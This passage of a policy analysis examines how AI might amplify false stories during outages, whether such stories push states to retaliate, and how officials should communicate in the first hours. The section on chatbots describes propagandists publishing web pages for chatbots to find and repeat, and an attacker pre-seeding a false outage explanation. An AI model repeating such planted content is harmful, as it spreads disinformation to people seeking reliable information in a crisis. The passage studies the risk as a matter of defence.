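Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already plentiful, but most people saw few of them, and a small group that looked for them saw most. Making more would therefore change little. Making them more convincing would not change much either, because a real photograph with a false caption often works well enough. They also doubted that personalised messages would be much more persuasive, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' result fairly well.

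Later evidence mostly supports them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-made political content from elections in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Storm-1516 attracted its 8% with 11 stories in about a year and a half, so volume can't explain that figure.

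Fakes also spread after the flash flood in Nepal on 26 August 2026. An AI-generated video appeared to show an F-16 fighter jet bombing a dam and causing the flood, but Lead Stories found that it had been online since May. Fake before-and-after pictures of a flooded town, which Lead Stories traced to OpenAI's tools, were new and were circulating within two days of the flood. They would have taken longer to make by hand. Neither fact check measured whether the fakes changed what anyone did.

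However, the argument that content was never scarce is weaker in the first hour of a local outage. An attacker reusing old lies won't have a believable notice from the right water company, in the right language, naming the streets that lost service that afternoon. AI can write one in seconds. This is an inference. A competent person could write the same notice in ten minutes, so AI helps most when an attacker wants hundreds of local versions or doesn't speak the language.

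Another worry is that AI could fake public support for a message as well as produce the message itself. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of large groups of AI-run personas that remember past conversations, coordinate with each other and adjust their messages to people's reactions. Earlier bots were easier to detect because they posted identical text. A swarm could make a claim seem popular by having many apparently independent personas agree with it in different words.

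If this works, it would help with distribution, which would answer part of Simon, Altay and Mercier's objection. It might matter especially during an outage, when people look to others to judge whether a warning is serious. But the paper forecasts what such systems could do and doesn't measure the effect of a real swarm. New accounts also have few followers, which is presumably why Storm-1516 pays people who already have an audience.

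People can also overestimate bots. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting Western right-wing parties had gone silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline.

### Asking a chatbot what happened

Even if no propagandist uses AI, a chatbot can also spread a false story when people ask it about a crisis. A chatbot that searches the web has to rely on what is there, which in the first hours may be a few official statements and many guesses.

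During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, studied about 130,000 posts involving Grok, the chatbot built into X. When users asked about an AI-made video of a wrecked airport, Grok sometimes said the damage was real and sometimes said it wasn't. It also placed the airport in several cities. Newer models may well do better, but even an excellent model can't look up a cause that engineers haven't found yet.

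Propagandists can try to exploit this by publishing pages for chatbots to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda in about a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated Russian disinformation. The figures probably differ because NewsGuard based its questions on claims the network had spread. In the Alyukov study, chatbots cited the network mostly when asked about subjects that reliable sites hadn't covered.

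An outage creates such a gap, and an attacker could try to fill it by publishing a false explanation beforehand. Nobody seems to have tested this during a real outage.

### Could one small team run both halves?

AI makes it easier for one team to have both hacking and propaganda skills. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* addresses the hacking side. Language models have long been able to write plausible false announcements, so a hacker no longer needs a separate propaganda team. The same agent that takes over a system could in principle also write a story that fits the damage.

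No public case shows this happening. The hijacked broadcasts of December 2023 come close, because the same Iranian group apparently broke into the streams and supplied the AI newsreader, but there is no evidence that it used AI for the break-in. A second Iranian group, CyberAv3ngers, took over a controller at a Pennsylvania water company in November 2023 and displayed an anti-Israel message on its screen. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that accounts linked to this group had asked ChatGPT about default passwords for industrial equipment. Nothing public connects the group's use of AI to the Pennsylvania attack, and the message displayed there was a threat rather than a false story.

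Lennart Maschmeyer describes a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so timing could be the hardest part of the attack. AI could ease that trade-off by making break-ins faster. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a propagandist still couldn't rely on a break-in finishing at a particular time.

The obvious solution is to break in early, wait, and start the outage when the story is ready. This requires stealth more than speed. Zero Energy did not test stealth, and the tools now in use are easy to detect. If AI agents become stealthy enough to stay in a network for weeks, coordinating the two halves of the attack will be much easier.

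Even then, the team would need an audience, and AI can't quickly give a new account the followers that Storm-1516's influencers have. A hijacked channel solves both the audience and timing problems, so hijacking one is probably where AI helps a small team most.

Combining the two halves of the attack would probably appeal most to states and activist groups that already pair hacking with messaging. AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), and criminals who want a ransom have little use for a public panic. For a large state, AI would mostly save money and time.

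### Which links could AI strengthen?

AI could plausibly strengthen all seven links between outages and false stories, but the evidence is much stronger for some links than for others. For example, false emergency calls with synthetic voices have already happened. In 2023 the news site Motherboard reported on a paid service that used them to send armed police to American schools and homes.

| Link | What AI could add | Evidence |
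|---|---|---|
| Unanswered questions | Instant local explanations, and chatbots that repeat them | Grok gave contradictory answers during a war. Nobody has measured this in an outage. |
| Silenced official channels | Cheaper break-ins to alert systems and websites | Inferred from AISI's tests |
| Hijacked trusted channel | Cheaper break-ins and a ready-made broadcast | An AI newsreader appeared on hijacked streams. |
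| Stolen documents | Faster sorting of stolen files, and forgeries to mix in with them | AI sorted stolen data in the 2025 espionage campaign, but for spying. |
| Changed public demand | Many local versions of a false warning | Inferred. The simulated attacks on London's grid and Chicago's roads needed only simple messages. |
| Diverted or endangered responders | Many false emergency calls at once | Synthetic voices have already sent police to false emergencies. |
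| Needless shutdown | More convincing forged warnings, and false alarms for automatic defences | Inferred |

The loop-gain model of the invented city gives a rough idea of what these changes would do. In the original scenario, 20.9% of calls failed. If AI doubles the number of residents the attackers' posts initially convince, the failure rate rises only to 23.6%, but if it instead doubles the hackers' direct damage, the rate rises to 39.1%.

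Both changes leave the loop gain at 0.45, so the effects still settle. AI could make the loop run away only by strengthening the links, for example if chatbots made each hour of outage more convincing as proof of the rumour, or if better-targeted warnings led each believer to make more calls. Doubling the strength of one link would raise the gain to 0.9, and doubling both would raise it to 1.8. There is no evidence that AI has changed either link by nearly that much.

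## Could a false story about a cyberattack push states towards conflict?

A false story could plausibly push two hostile states into trading cyberattacks, but no war is known to have started that way. Surveys and war games suggest that people and leaders usually hold back after a cyberattack that kills nobody. This restraint seems weakest when people believe the attack was deadly, when they already see the suspect as an enemy, or when a war is under way.

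### From an outage to a culprit

Suppose the invented city's phone network fails during a dispute with a neighbouring country. Engineers don't yet know whether hackers caused the failure. A false story blames the neighbour and adds that patients died because nobody could call an ambulance. Angry residents demand a response, and the government has to choose one before investigators have finished. If it attacks the neighbour's networks and the neighbour retaliates, the city will suffer more outages, which will make the original story look true. This would be a loop, but it would run through two governments, and each cycle would probably take days or weeks.

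A false story about a cyberattack could start without any attack. Georgia Tech mentions a supposed cyberattack on a Florida water plant that turned out to be an employee's mistake. Laura Loomer's claim that foreign adversaries caused the American outages of November 2026 also needed no attack.

A false story can do the most harm while nobody knows who carried out the attack. Political Science Now's *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* argues that, during this uncertainty, people rely on what a narrow range of leaders tell them and blame familiar enemies. A propagandist may therefore need very little evidence if the story blames a country the audience already distrusts.

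### Qatar, 2017: cause or pretext?

Hackers used the website of Qatar's state news agency to publish remarks that the country's emir had never made, including praise for Iran and Hamas. This is the best-documented case of a hacked message followed by a break in relations between states. It involved no outage, and the false story wasn't about a cyberattack, but the case still helps in judging how much a false story can influence governments.

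| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | Hackers enter the news agency's systems, according to Qatar. |
| 24 May, 12:13 a.m. | The false remarks appear. |
| 5 June | Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar. |
| 6 June | US officials say they suspect Russian hackers. |
| 16 July | *The Washington Post* reports that US intelligence officials blame the UAE. |
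| 17 July | The UAE denies it. |

Qatar's government said it sent alerts about the hoax within 45 minutes, according to The Week's *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites*. But Saudi and Emirati media kept insisting that the remarks were real, as Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* (2017) describes.

There is some reason to think the hack caused the break. Rice University's *Qatar and Persian Gulf crisis explored in new book* calls the hack the "triggering event". Kuwait's emir, who was mediating, later recalled at a news conference with Donald Trump that nobody had mentioned a dispute when Gulf leaders met Trump in Riyadh that May, days before the false remarks appeared (White House transcript, 2017).

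However, the quarrel was much older than the hack. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar for several months in 2014 over similar complaints. In its 2017 announcement, printed in The National's *Saudi Arabia statement on severing Qatar ties*, Saudi Arabia cited "grave violations" over several years, including support for terrorist groups. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2017) accused Qatar of breaking earlier agreements. Ynetnews' *Qatar* repeats a CNN report that Saudi Arabia also cited the false remarks, so they may have been one reason among several. The four states later made 13 demands, including that Qatar close the broadcaster Al Jazeera, an old grievance unrelated to the remarks.

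If the American intelligence claim is right, the UAE was almost certainly not misled by the remarks, because its own government had them planted. Al-Bab quotes the *Post*'s report that senior Emirati officials discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the remarks appeared. But the claim came from unnamed officials, and the UAE's foreign affairs minister called it untrue, according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017). Qatar also said it had traced an internet address used in the hack to the UAE, but this is weaker evidence because hackers can route their traffic through another country. WTVR's *US suspects Russian hackers planted fake news behind Qatar crisis* (2017) reported that Russians were suspected earlier, but the UAE could have hired them.

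The hack looks more like a pretext than a cause. It probably affected the timing of the break and made the decision easier to justify at home. Officials in the other three capitals may have believed the remarks at first, but they had 12 days to check them before cutting ties. Qatar's denial was unlikely to stop these governments because they could use the story even if they didn't believe it.

Even so, the break was serious. Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border, and all four states shut their airspace to Qatari planes. Chua (2018) judges in *Political Warfare with Other Means* that the campaign failed, because Qatar refused the demands, Kuwait and Oman kept their ties with it, and Turkey and Iran sent food. Turkey also sent more soldiers to its base in Qatar, which drew another country's army into the dispute. The dispute lasted until January 2021.

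It is unclear how close the Qatar dispute came to war. In September 2017 Kuwait's emir said that "we have stopped any military action". The four states replied that they had never considered any, according to The National's *Quartet says military action against Qatar was never considered*. The Intercept reported in 2018, citing current and former US officials, that Saudi Arabia had planned an invasion. Even if Saudi Arabia did plan one, the false remarks would be a poor explanation for such a large decision.

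### Pakistan and India, March 2026: revenge within a day

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, hijackers took over the satellite signal of Geo News, a leading Pakistani channel. They struck as the 9 p.m. bulletin began, according to The News International's *Geo News targeted during prime time, distances itself from hacked message* (2026). NewsX reports that one message read "Your Army is Your Enemy" and another urged viewers to rise up against the military. Hijackers also hit ARY News and Samaa, and advertisements supporting Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, appeared on Pakistani news sites.

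The next day, according to Arab News' *‘Pakistan Cyber Force’ group hacks India’s ABP News* (2026), a group calling itself Pakistan Cyber Force broke into ABP News, a Hindi-language channel in India, and showed speeches by Pakistan's military chief. The article's source is Pakistan's state broadcaster, Radio Pakistan, which called the hack a "retaliatory attack on India". Neither ABP nor the Indian government seems to have confirmed the hack.

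Nobody had shown that India was responsible for the first hijackings. Digital Rights Monitor (2026) reported that no one had claimed them and that the information ministry and the broadcasting regulator had made no statement. The advertisements praised Mossad, which pointed to Israel, but anyone could have written that praise. The hijackers could also have come from Afghanistan, with which Pakistan was fighting a border war, or from among the Pakistani army's many opponents at home. India was a familiar enemy, and the two countries had exchanged missile strikes less than a year earlier.

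The group may have sincerely blamed India, but a day is a short time to break into a television channel. The group may already have had access to ABP and been waiting for an excuse to act, as some of Qatar's neighbours seem to have been.

No report suggests that either government used force over the hijackings. ProPakistani's *Govt Asks TV News Channels to Tighten Cybersecurity After Recent Attacks* (2026) reports that Pakistan set up a committee to oversee broadcasters' cybersecurity. The activist hackers were much quicker to retaliate, perhaps because they didn't have to convince an intelligence agency or risk a war in their own name. The danger is that the other side may treat such a group as an arm of the state. Radio Pakistan's approving coverage would have made that conclusion easier to reach, whether or not it was correct.

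### Would the public demand retaliation?

Deaths greatly affect public support for retaliation, according to *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021). The study, run in October 2018, had 607 participants in the United States, 597 in Britain and 644 in Israel. A control group saw no news report. The others watched invented television news reports in which terrorists either derailed a train, killing seven passengers, or stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each attack had a conventional version and a cyber version, in which the perpetrator was still unidentified. All participants then rated their support for cyber strikes and missile strikes on the attacker, from 1 to 6.

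The deadly cyberattack produced about as much support for retaliation as the deadly conventional one. Support was roughly 0.4 points lower after the cyber theft, a modest difference about as large as the one between people one to two points apart on a seven-point left-right political scale. The difference came mainly from the British and Israeli participants, and the type of attack made no clear difference to the Americans.

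People in the control group, who saw no news report, supported retaliation as strongly as those who had watched a report of a deadly attack. A follow-up with 737 people found that those who saw no report were imagining an attack with many casualties. This suggests that support for retaliation could be high early in a crisis, when people know only that someone has attacked, and fall once they learn that nobody died. But the survey may have led participants to imagine casualties, because its questions about missile strikes implied that the attack was serious.

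Shandler and colleagues also found that anger, rather than anxiety, connected the news reports to support for retaliation. They estimate that the anger caused by the cyberattacks raised support by only about 0.1 points, and viewers were no more supportive overall than the control group. Anger could still help a false story, because earlier research they cite found that angry people will support punishing someone who merely resembles the culprit.

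*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024) tested how sure people need to be about who carried out a cyberattack before they support retaliation. It asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China had attacked the United States in one scenario, and 40% certain that Britain had in the other. The scenarios also varied the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation.

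Public support for a response fell as certainty about the attacker fell. Georgia Tech reports that the public's threshold for backing a response was about 60% certainty, though it varied with the suspect. At 50% certainty, people were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

Sixty per cent is a low standard, because a government that always retaliated at that level would punish the wrong country four times in ten if the agencies' estimates were accurate. The experiment also gave people an exact figure, which a false story would not. A post saying that "everyone knows" China did it may make readers far more certain than the evidence allows, especially if officials say nothing.

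### Evidence for restraint

Other research suggests that people treat cyberattacks as less serious than physical ones. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that the public was less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects. People also preferred restraint after foreign interference in an election.

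Shandler and colleagues found that a deadly cyberattack produces as much support for retaliation as an equally deadly conventional attack, which conflicts with Kreps and Schneider's result. They suggest that the framing matters, because the reports in their study described terrorism and people judge an attack partly by who they think is behind it. If so, people's restraint in responding to cyberattacks depends partly on what they call the attack, which a false story can change.

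War games have produced similar results. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen simulated crises between rival states and found that players tended to choose limited responses, often using cyber operations as an alternative to force. Schneider reported that players in games at the US Naval War College were also reluctant to answer cyberattacks with military strikes. This is better evidence about leaders than a public survey, since many players are officers or officials. But players don't face pressure from frightened voters, and nobody dies if they wait too long or choose the wrong target.

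Given these findings, a false story about an ordinary outage is unlikely to start a war in peacetime. Most outages kill nobody, and a government that waits a week for better evidence usually loses little. It can also respond by imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats, and reverse those steps if the evidence changes.

### When restraint might fail

A false report of deaths could remove some of this restraint without the hackers hurting anyone. Such a report may be hard to disprove, because people die in hospitals every day, including during outages. In 2020, a ransomware attack led Düsseldorf's university hospital to turn away a patient, who then died. German prosecutors could not establish that the delay had caused the death, but Shandler and colleagues still cite the case as a cyberattack that led to a death.

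Restraint is also less reliable during a war, because leaders who are already using force don't have to decide whether a cyberattack justifies it, only what to hit next. A false story may add little between countries that are already bombing each other, since they have other reasons to continue. It could do more harm by drawing in a country that has stayed out. In a very small example, hackers attacked ABP to take revenge on India for hijackings that happened during a war over Iran.

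An outage in military communications would probably be the most dangerous kind. American cyber operations disrupted Iran's communications before the air strikes of February 2026, so a commander who loses contact with headquarters during a crisis now has good reason to expect bombing. A false report that a neighbour caused the failure would only have to convince a few officers, who might have only minutes to decide how to respond. Surveys of the public are very weak evidence of what those officers would do.

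## What should officials say in the first hours?

Within the first hour of an outage, officials should say what has failed, what they do and don't know, what people should do, and when the next update will come. They should leave the cause open until they have evidence. Research gives this advice moderate support, but most of the experiments tested students or paid volunteers reading about invented crises, rather than frightened people whose phones didn't work. Correcting a false story seems to work better than warning people about it beforehand, though a correction helps only the people it reaches.

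### Advice from public health

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed its crisis and emergency risk communication model after the anthrax letters of 2001, when officials had to explain a danger that scientists did not yet fully understand. The model has six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect.

It is hard to be both first and right when engineers are still looking for the fault. Under the model, officials should still speak first and be honest about what nobody knows yet. CDC's *Crisis Emergency Risk Communication Checklist* tells officials not to over-reassure people, because the aim is "calm concern". They should separate what they know from what they don't, and explain how they will find out more. According to CDC training slides, rumours do more damage than hard truths, and taking action calms anxiety.

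CDC's *Crisis & Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) Manual* calls the framework "evidence-based." *Being First, Being Right, and Being Credible Since 2002* (Miller, Collin and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that critics say it lacks the coherence to guide research. A trial of the whole framework would be very difficult because nobody can deliberately give half a city bad advice during a disaster. It is better to treat the framework as a checklist and look at the evidence for each item.

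### Who gets the blame

Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory is mainly about protecting an organisation's reputation. It predicts that people will think worse of an organisation the more they hold it responsible for a crisis. An organisation hit by a natural disaster or sabotage gets little blame, one whose equipment breaks gets somewhat more, and one that ignored a known danger gets the most. Under the theory, an organisation should first tell people how to protect themselves. Then, the more blame it faces, the more it should apologise and compensate people instead of making excuses, and it should deny a crisis only if there isn't one.

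In a typical test, participants (often students) read a short report about a company in trouble and rate the company. Liang Ma and Mengqi Zhan combined such studies in 2016 and found that blame was strongly linked to a worse reputation. Choosing the response that Coombs recommends made a much smaller difference. The studies measured people's opinions of a company and didn't test whether they followed its safety advice.

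A phone company looks less careless if it blames hackers for a failure than if it admits that it postponed an upgrade. Companies therefore have a reason to blame an attack before they know the cause, and officials should be wary of repeating such a claim.

### Disclosing bad news first

Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal damaging facts about their own side before the opponent can. In a 1993 study by Kipling Williams and colleagues, mock jurors thought a defendant was less likely to be guilty if the defence mentioned his earlier convictions than if the prosecution did. In a 2005 study by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, students rated a company as more credible if it disclosed a crisis itself.

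Evidence from real crises is weaker. In 2011 Shelley Wigley compared news coverage of two New York governors. David Paterson, who voluntarily disclosed his affairs, received fewer and more favourable stories than Eliot Spitzer, whom journalists exposed as a client of a prostitution ring. But Spitzer's scandal was also worse, which could explain some of the difference.

These studies compare disclosing bad news with having someone else reveal it, so they don't show that disclosure is better for an organisation's reputation than a secret that never comes out. The public may still have a right to know. Customers usually notice an outage before the company announces it, but the company can still be the first to explain it, or to disclose something customers can't see, such as a theft of their data.

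### A first statement

Suppose one of the invented city's two mobile networks fails at 5 p.m. The city and the network operator could issue this statement at 5:30:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| What has failed | "One of the city's two mobile networks stopped working at 5 p.m. The other network is working but very busy." |
| What we know | "Engineers have found the equipment that stopped. They expect to restore service between 8 and 11 p.m." |
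| What we don't know | "We do not know the cause. Specialists are checking for both a fault and an attack." |
| What to do | "Send a text instead of calling if you can. Keep calls for emergencies." |
| Next update | "We will report again at 6:30 p.m., even if nothing has changed." |

If a rumour about poisoned water appears at six, the water company should not immediately say that the water is safe. It could say that its sensors show nothing unusual, that staff are testing samples and that it will publish the results at seven. If the sensors haven't been checked, it should say so.

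The loop-gain model gives a rough estimate of what such a statement might achieve. In the original scenario, 20.9% of calls fail and 36.4% of residents believe the story. If the request to text reduced each believer's effect on the network by a fifth, and regular updates made the outage a fifth less effective at creating believers, those figures would fall to 15.7% and 23.9%. Nobody has measured whether a good statement has effects of that size.

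### Why the cause should stay open

An early mistake about the cause is hard to correct. After bombs killed 193 people on trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA within hours and kept doing so as evidence of a jihadist attack appeared. The government lost the general election three days after the bombings, and many voters accused it of misleading them.

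Early evidence in a cyberattack may be planted. Malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of its code pointed to North Korean hackers. The organisers confirmed the attack within two days but refused to name a culprit. That turned out to be wise, because researchers later showed that someone had forged one of those clues, and the US and British governments blamed Russia's military intelligence agency.

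Officials can rule out a cause when they have evidence against it, as Microsoft did in November 2026, but they should not expect this to end the speculation. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read that a warehouse fire had been blamed on paint and gas cylinders stored in a cupboard, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less often if they also learned of evidence of arson, which gave them another explanation. In the first hours of an outage, officials may have no other explanation, so they should at least say who is looking for one.

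"There is no evidence of an attack" is also risky, because it may mean either that investigators have looked thoroughly and found nothing or that they haven't started looking.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust slightly at first and may prevent a larger loss later. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They gave participants facts about subjects such as unemployment and immigration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the numbers were. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust in the numbers and their source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. This is a reason for officials to give a range, such as "between 8 and 11 p.m.", rather than say "probably this evening".

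False confidence can do more harm than admitting uncertainty if the facts change. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty, then gave them less favourable news about how well the vaccine worked. The news did more damage among people who had read the confident version.

Openness can still have an immediate downside. In experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine.

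None of these participants was waiting for a phone network to come back. In an outage, though, people can soon check whether officials' updates were accurate. If a city gives three honest estimates, people will probably be more willing to believe what it says about the water.

### Does warning people in advance work?

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chang Lu and colleagues combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Prebunking made misinformation seem less credible by 0.36 standard deviations, so the average person who received it was more sceptical than about 64% of those who didn't. It was unclear whether prebunking made people less willing to share the misinformation.

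The effect was much smaller in the best-known field test. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, viewers answered one question that asked them to identify a technique, and did about five percentage points better than people who hadn't seen the video. That is useful if millions of people watch, but recognising a technique in a quiz is very different from ignoring a frightening text during a blackout.

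The benefit also fades. In five experiments with 11,759 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that text and video prebunks could work for about a month, that the effect of games faded sooner, and that reminders helped the benefit last. A city that prebunks once a year would therefore have little protection for most of the year.

Researchers also dispute what prebunking games teach. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies and concluded that players became more inclined to call everything false, without getting better at telling true news from false. If that is right, a badly designed prebunk could make people doubt a genuine evacuation order.

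### Do corrections work?

Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy (2018) combined 65 studies of corrections with 23,604 participants. The average effect was moderate, with a correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and holding more accurate beliefs. Rebuttals after the false claim worked better (0.38) than warnings before it (0.16). Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern when they labelled headlines as true or false. A week later, labels shown just after the headline reduced mistakes by about 25%, compared with 6% for labels shown just before it.

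A correction can reduce belief in a false claim for weeks, far longer than most outages last. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later.

The main doubt is whether corrections reach people outside the laboratory, where they aren't paid to read them. A 2020 trial in Zimbabwe is encouraging. Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and Shelley Liu worked with a civil society group that sent its WhatsApp subscribers messages correcting COVID-19 myths. The researchers randomised when people received the messages. Knowledge rose by 0.26 standard deviations, and the share of people breaking lockdown rules fell by an estimated 30 percentage points. The lockdown estimate is imprecise because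 it comes from an indirect survey method, and the subscribers already trusted the sender. Still, the trial is better evidence than most about what people do after reading a correction.

### Hawaii, 2018: a correction after 38 minutes

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a phone alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill". The employee later said he had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The governor learned within about two minutes that the alert was false. The agency posted a denial on Twitter after 13 minutes, but the correction did not reach people's phones until 38 minutes after the alert.

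The facts were clear almost immediately, but the correction was delayed because the agency had none ready to send and its staff thought they needed approval from FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Meanwhile, worried callers jammed emergency lines, so the false message overloaded a service without any hacker being involved.

Bhavini Murthy and colleagues at the CDC (2019) sorted more than 14,000 tweets from before and after the correction. During the alert, people mostly tried to understand it, check it and pass it on, and many were frightened. Afterwards, new themes included distrust of the authorities and complaints that people hadn't known what to do. The tweets can't show whether a faster correction would have preserved more trust, though it would have shortened the fear.

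### Ukraine, 2022: a warning two weeks early

On 2 March 2022 the Ukrainian government's centre for strategic communication asked people to imagine seeing Zelensky announce a surrender on television, and told them the video would be a deepfake. The fake appeared two weeks later and failed.

Researchers often cite this as a success for prebunking. The timing was good, since the gap between the warning and the video was about as long as prebunking effects last in laboratory studies, and the warning was specific enough for people to recognise the video. But the video was crude and Zelensky answered it quickly, so it might have failed without the warning. Isolating the warning's effect would have required comparing Ukrainians who saw it with similar people who didn't.

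Warnings about deepfakes can also make people doubt real footage. John Twomey and colleagues (2023) studied tweets about deepfakes during the invasion and found many people dismissing real footage as fake. The Ukrainian warning limited this risk by describing one specific message. A general warning that "any video may be fake" would have given people a reason to doubt Zelensky's reply too.

### A denial that repeats the rumour

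In December 2026, during a scare about AI and encryption, a US official told reporters, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). These denials could have spread the rumours to people who had not heard them.

Officials can repeat a rumour in order to correct it, at least as far as belief is concerned. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2020) tested whether corrections make people believe false claims they had never heard before, in three experiments with 1,718 people. A week later, those who had seen the corrections did not believe the claims more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

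In a bank run, however, depositors may withdraw their money if they think others will, whatever they themselves believe about the bank. In autumn 2022, as people speculated about Credit Suisse on social media, its chief executive told staff in a memo that the bank had strong capital and liquidity. The memo became news over the weekend, and on Monday the shares briefly fell by more than 10%. The bank had serious problems and collapsed the following March, so the memo itself may have done little harm. But it drew attention to the bank's health without giving depositors a new reason to stay.

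A denial is better when it gives people a fact they can use. "Cash machines and transfers at all the city's banks are working, and the central bank will report again at six" would be more useful than "accounts are not being drained", provided that someone has confirmed the machines and transfers are working.

### December 2026: when officials can't give the details

The encryption scare was a harder test because those who knew the most could not safely explain it. On Wednesday 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which had signed that statement, issued its own notice telling the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate"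 their move to newer encryption. The notice called the discoveries a "significant threat" (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026).

Both statements can be true, because a weakness may pose no danger to the public this week and still be urgent for a military network that will take years to upgrade. But neither statement explained this, so other people offered their own interpretations. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, suggested in a post that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. He later deleted the post.

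Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on Saturday. The companies confirmed that both had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and said the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public". They did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods.

| Date in December | Bitcoin's price |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 1 | Closes near $59,600 |
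| Thursday 3 | Falls by almost 14% |
| Friday 4 | Reaches $50,330 |
| Saturday 5, hours before the joint statement | Falls below $42,000 |
| Three minutes after the statement | Rises from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 |
| That afternoon | Back near $43,200 |

The prices show that the joint statement did not cause the crash, because nearly all of the fall came before it, and that it reassured investors for only a few hours. Bitcoin had been falling since the autumn for other reasons too, including a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October. The prices come from BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) and *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026), Cabral's *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (2026), and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

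Even investors who believed the companies' whole statement could have sold sensibly, rather than in panic. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography to prove who may spend a coin, and the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affected that cryptography. Naming the algorithm might have settled the question, but it could also have helped attackers find the weaknesses.

The companies could have done better without revealing more. In their statement, they directed organisations to the NSA's advice but did not tell ordinary people whether they needed to do anything, and they gave no date for another update. Both companies had joined other technology firms on Wednesday in backing the NSA's call for faster upgrades, as Caputo and colleagues report, but they did not give their own account of the weaknesses until Saturday. Research on stealing thunder suggests that they should have done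 so on Wednesday, before anyone else could interpret the warning. They may not have been free to, since they were consulting officials about what to disclose and when.

Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Knodel describes how cryptographers set up a review group to give measured advice about a separate Anthropic discovery. On its new website, the group promised a statement, and people took the site's existence as a sign of catastrophe. Waiting works only while outsiders don't know that news is coming, and it is never an option when a city's phones have stopped working.

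Sabin warns that after several scares like this, fewer people may believe the next warning. Research on tornadoes provides some evidence for this. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of previous warnings had been false alarms. Officials therefore shouldn't exaggerate a cyberattack to get people's attention, even if it would work the first time.

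### Does publicising a campaign help the attackers?

Some attackers want officials to talk about them. A group that falsely claims to have hacked a voting system gains credibility if the interior minister holds a press conference about it. But if officials say nothing, the people who have already seen the claim get no answer.

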